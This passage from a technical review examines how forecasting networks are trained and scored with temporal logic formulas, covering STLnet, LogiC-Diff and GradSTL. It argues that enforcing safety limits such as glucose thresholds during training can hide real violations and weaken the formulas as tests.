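The corrected forecasts always satisfied the formula. STLnet also lowered the LSTM's error for all six properties, but it raised the transformer's error for the range and change-limit properties, contrary to Ma and colleagues' statement that it lowers the error for all six.

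They also predicted six air pollutants at 130 locations in Beijing from a year of hourly readings. On average, the satisfaction rate rose from 20% to over 70%, and the RMSE fell from about 150 to 130. The error fell on longer forecasts, from 162 to 132 at 18 steps, but barely changed at five steps.

Two later papers extended the idea. *Formal Logic Enabled Personalized Federated Learning Through Property Inference* (2024) infers the formulas from each participant's data instead of asking an expert. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) builds the correction into forecasts that are probability distributions.

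*LogiC-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) addresses faulty and manipulated sensor data. The method moves the input toward the nearest sequence that satisfies a set of rules, makes a forecast, and then corrects the forecast in the same way. At both stages, it blends the corrected sequence with a reconstruction from a diffusion model. On Los Angeles traffic and air quality data with a randomly chosen sensor fault, it lowered the mean squared error from 0.283 to 0.187 and raised rule satisfaction from 84.5% to 87.6%.

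The same study included a baseline modeled on STLnet that did not correct the finished forecasts. On clean data, its satisfaction rate was 88.1%, compared with 87.5% for an ordinary transformer, a difference well within the margin of error. Its forecast error was slightly higher, at 0.164 compared with 0.154. The large gains from 2020 did not appear in this comparison, where the ordinary transformer already satisfied most of the rules.

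### What GradSTL proves

A mistake in the code that computes a score or its gradient can spoil training without an error message. Chevallier and colleagues reduce this risk in GradSTL by defining the score and its gradient in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Isabelle then generates the OCaml code that PyTorch calls during training, so nobody writes it by hand.

There are two main theorems. The first states that if the score's limit is positive as the smoothing parameter T (the temperature) goes to zero, the formula is true, and if the limit is negative, the formula is false. The second states that the gradient function is the correct derivative of the smooth score for any T above zero.

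Training uses a T above zero, where only the second theorem applies directly. The gradient is correct for the smooth score, but that score may have the wrong sign, as in the example with T = 10. The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while a program rounds. The translation to OCaml relies on a small trusted layer.

The first theorem covers only the sign of the score, not its size. GradSTL includes the limits of the time window in the minimum and maximum, along with the margins. If the forecast is a steady 150 mg/dL and glucose must stay above 70 for 15 minutes, the standard score is 80. By the published rules, GradSTL's score without smoothing is 15 if time is in minutes and 80 if it is in seconds. If the current reading is 60 and the rest are well above 70, the score is 0 instead of −10, and the current reading gets no gradient. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which doesn't cover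 a score of zero. But a developer shouldn't use these scores to judge how far off the forecast can be before the requirement is violated.

Proofs about the evaluator can't show that the formula is the right one or that a network trained with it predicts well. In the published case study, which doesn't involve a forecaster, 500 optimization steps directly adjust the points of a simulated robot's path until the path satisfies the formula.

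### Facts about the world and safety limits

Ma and colleagues assume that the real sequences satisfy the formula, and correction makes sense when that is true. If a network predicts a water level of −3 cm in a tank, moving the prediction to 0 always brings it closer to the real level, which can't be negative. But real glucose can fall below 70. If a network predicts 60 and the real value turns out to be 50, moving the prediction to 70 doubles the error and removes the warning of low glucose.

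The test is whether a correct record of the real signal could ever break the formula:

| Requirement | Can the real signal break it? | Should training enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The level in a tank is never negative | no | yes |
| The dew point is never above the air temperature | no, apart from measurement error | yes |
| Air pressure at sea level stays between 980 and 1,045 hPa | yes, in a severe storm | no |
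| At least one patrol car is near a school every day | yes | no |
| Glucose stays above 70 mg/dL | yes | no |

Published rule sets mix physical laws with rules that describe ordinary conditions. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) penalizes generated weather sequences for breaking either the dew point rule or the pressure range, although the pressure range describes ordinary weather, not a physical law. The patrol car rule is one of STLnet's example properties. *LogiC-Diff* includes a "recovery" rule that requires a value to eventually return to a safe range and stay there, which may not happen in an emergency. Because this method can also alter the input, it could treat a real emergency as a sensor fault.

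A rule inferred from data can fail on new data. If a patient's glucose stayed above 70 during two weeks of recording, the rule "always above 70" fits every reading, but a network trained to satisfy it would be worst at predicting the patient's first low.

The wording of a rule also matters. "The sensor reads between 40 and 400" is a fact about the sensor, so a forecast of sensor readings should obey it, but a forecast of the patient's actual glucose need not, because actual glucose can be below 40.

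Forcing a single forecast to satisfy a formula can make it less accurate, even when the formula is true of all the data. In STLnet's artificial spike data, every sequence contains a spike, but its time is random. When the time can't be predicted, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a low, flat line with no spike. Adding a spike at a guessed step satisfies the formula but may increase the error, which is probably why correction raised the LSTM's RMSE from 1.151 to 1.162. A forecaster that generates many possible futures doesn't have this problem, because each future can have its spike at a different time.

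### How training can hide a violation

A simple calculation shows what happens if the training enforces a safety limit. Suppose a network trained on squared error alone would predict a lowest glucose value of v, and the network is flexible enough to minimize the new loss separately for every history. With the penalty of Leung and colleagues, any v below 70 rises by λ/2, but no higher than 70. With STLnet's loss and squared distances, the prediction becomes βv + (1 − β) × 70. For λ = 8 and β = 0.5:

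| Trained on error alone | With the penalty | STLnet, network alone | STLnet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 67 | 70 | 68.5 | 70 |
| 50 | 54 | 60 | 70 |

STLnet's network halves the depth of every predicted low but keeps the lows in order, so adjusting the alert level could recover the same alarms. The penalty maps every value between 66 and 70 to the same number, so no alert level can separate them. Correction maps all lows to the same number, including the most dangerous.

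This argument is based on the loss functions, and none of the experiments above tests it. They measure average error and satisfaction, not how many real violations the trained network misses. STLnet's artificial data contains no real violations. One could test the argument by training the same forecaster with and without the safety limit, setting both alarms to the same false-alarm rate, and counting the missed violations. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) judges forecasters partly by the share of true violations they predict, but it doesn't compare these two kinds of training.

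A safety limit can still help in training if the loss rewards forecasts for matching the real data's score rather than for staying within the limit. One option is to penalize the size of the score error, so that missing a violation is penalized as much as predicting a false one of the same size. The loss that Dong and colleagues used to choose dropout settings follows a similar principle. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) also penalizes a network that flags unsafe control actions when its output disagrees with safety formulas, so the network learns to flag the actions that the formulas classify as unsafe.

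### The score after training

Enforcing a formula weakens its value as a test, even if the formula states a fact. A network that outputs random numbers satisfies every rule once a program has corrected its output. An and colleagues report two methods that both reached 100% satisfaction under the same attack on the input, with mean squared errors of 0.225 and 0.173. (Their text gives 0.322 for the first, but the satisfaction rate would be 100% either way.)

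The weather study uses the same thresholds in the training penalty and in the measure of violations. This avoids a mismatch between the two, but a low violation rate then shows mainly that the penalty worked. The violation rate before correction and the size of each correction are more informative, because a network that needs large corrections hasn't learned the rule, even if its final satisfaction rate is high.

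Formulas left out of training are still useful as tests. For example, a developer can train a glucose forecaster to respect a limit on the rate of change, then test whether it predicts low glucose correctly, as long as they don't use the test result to choose the training settings.
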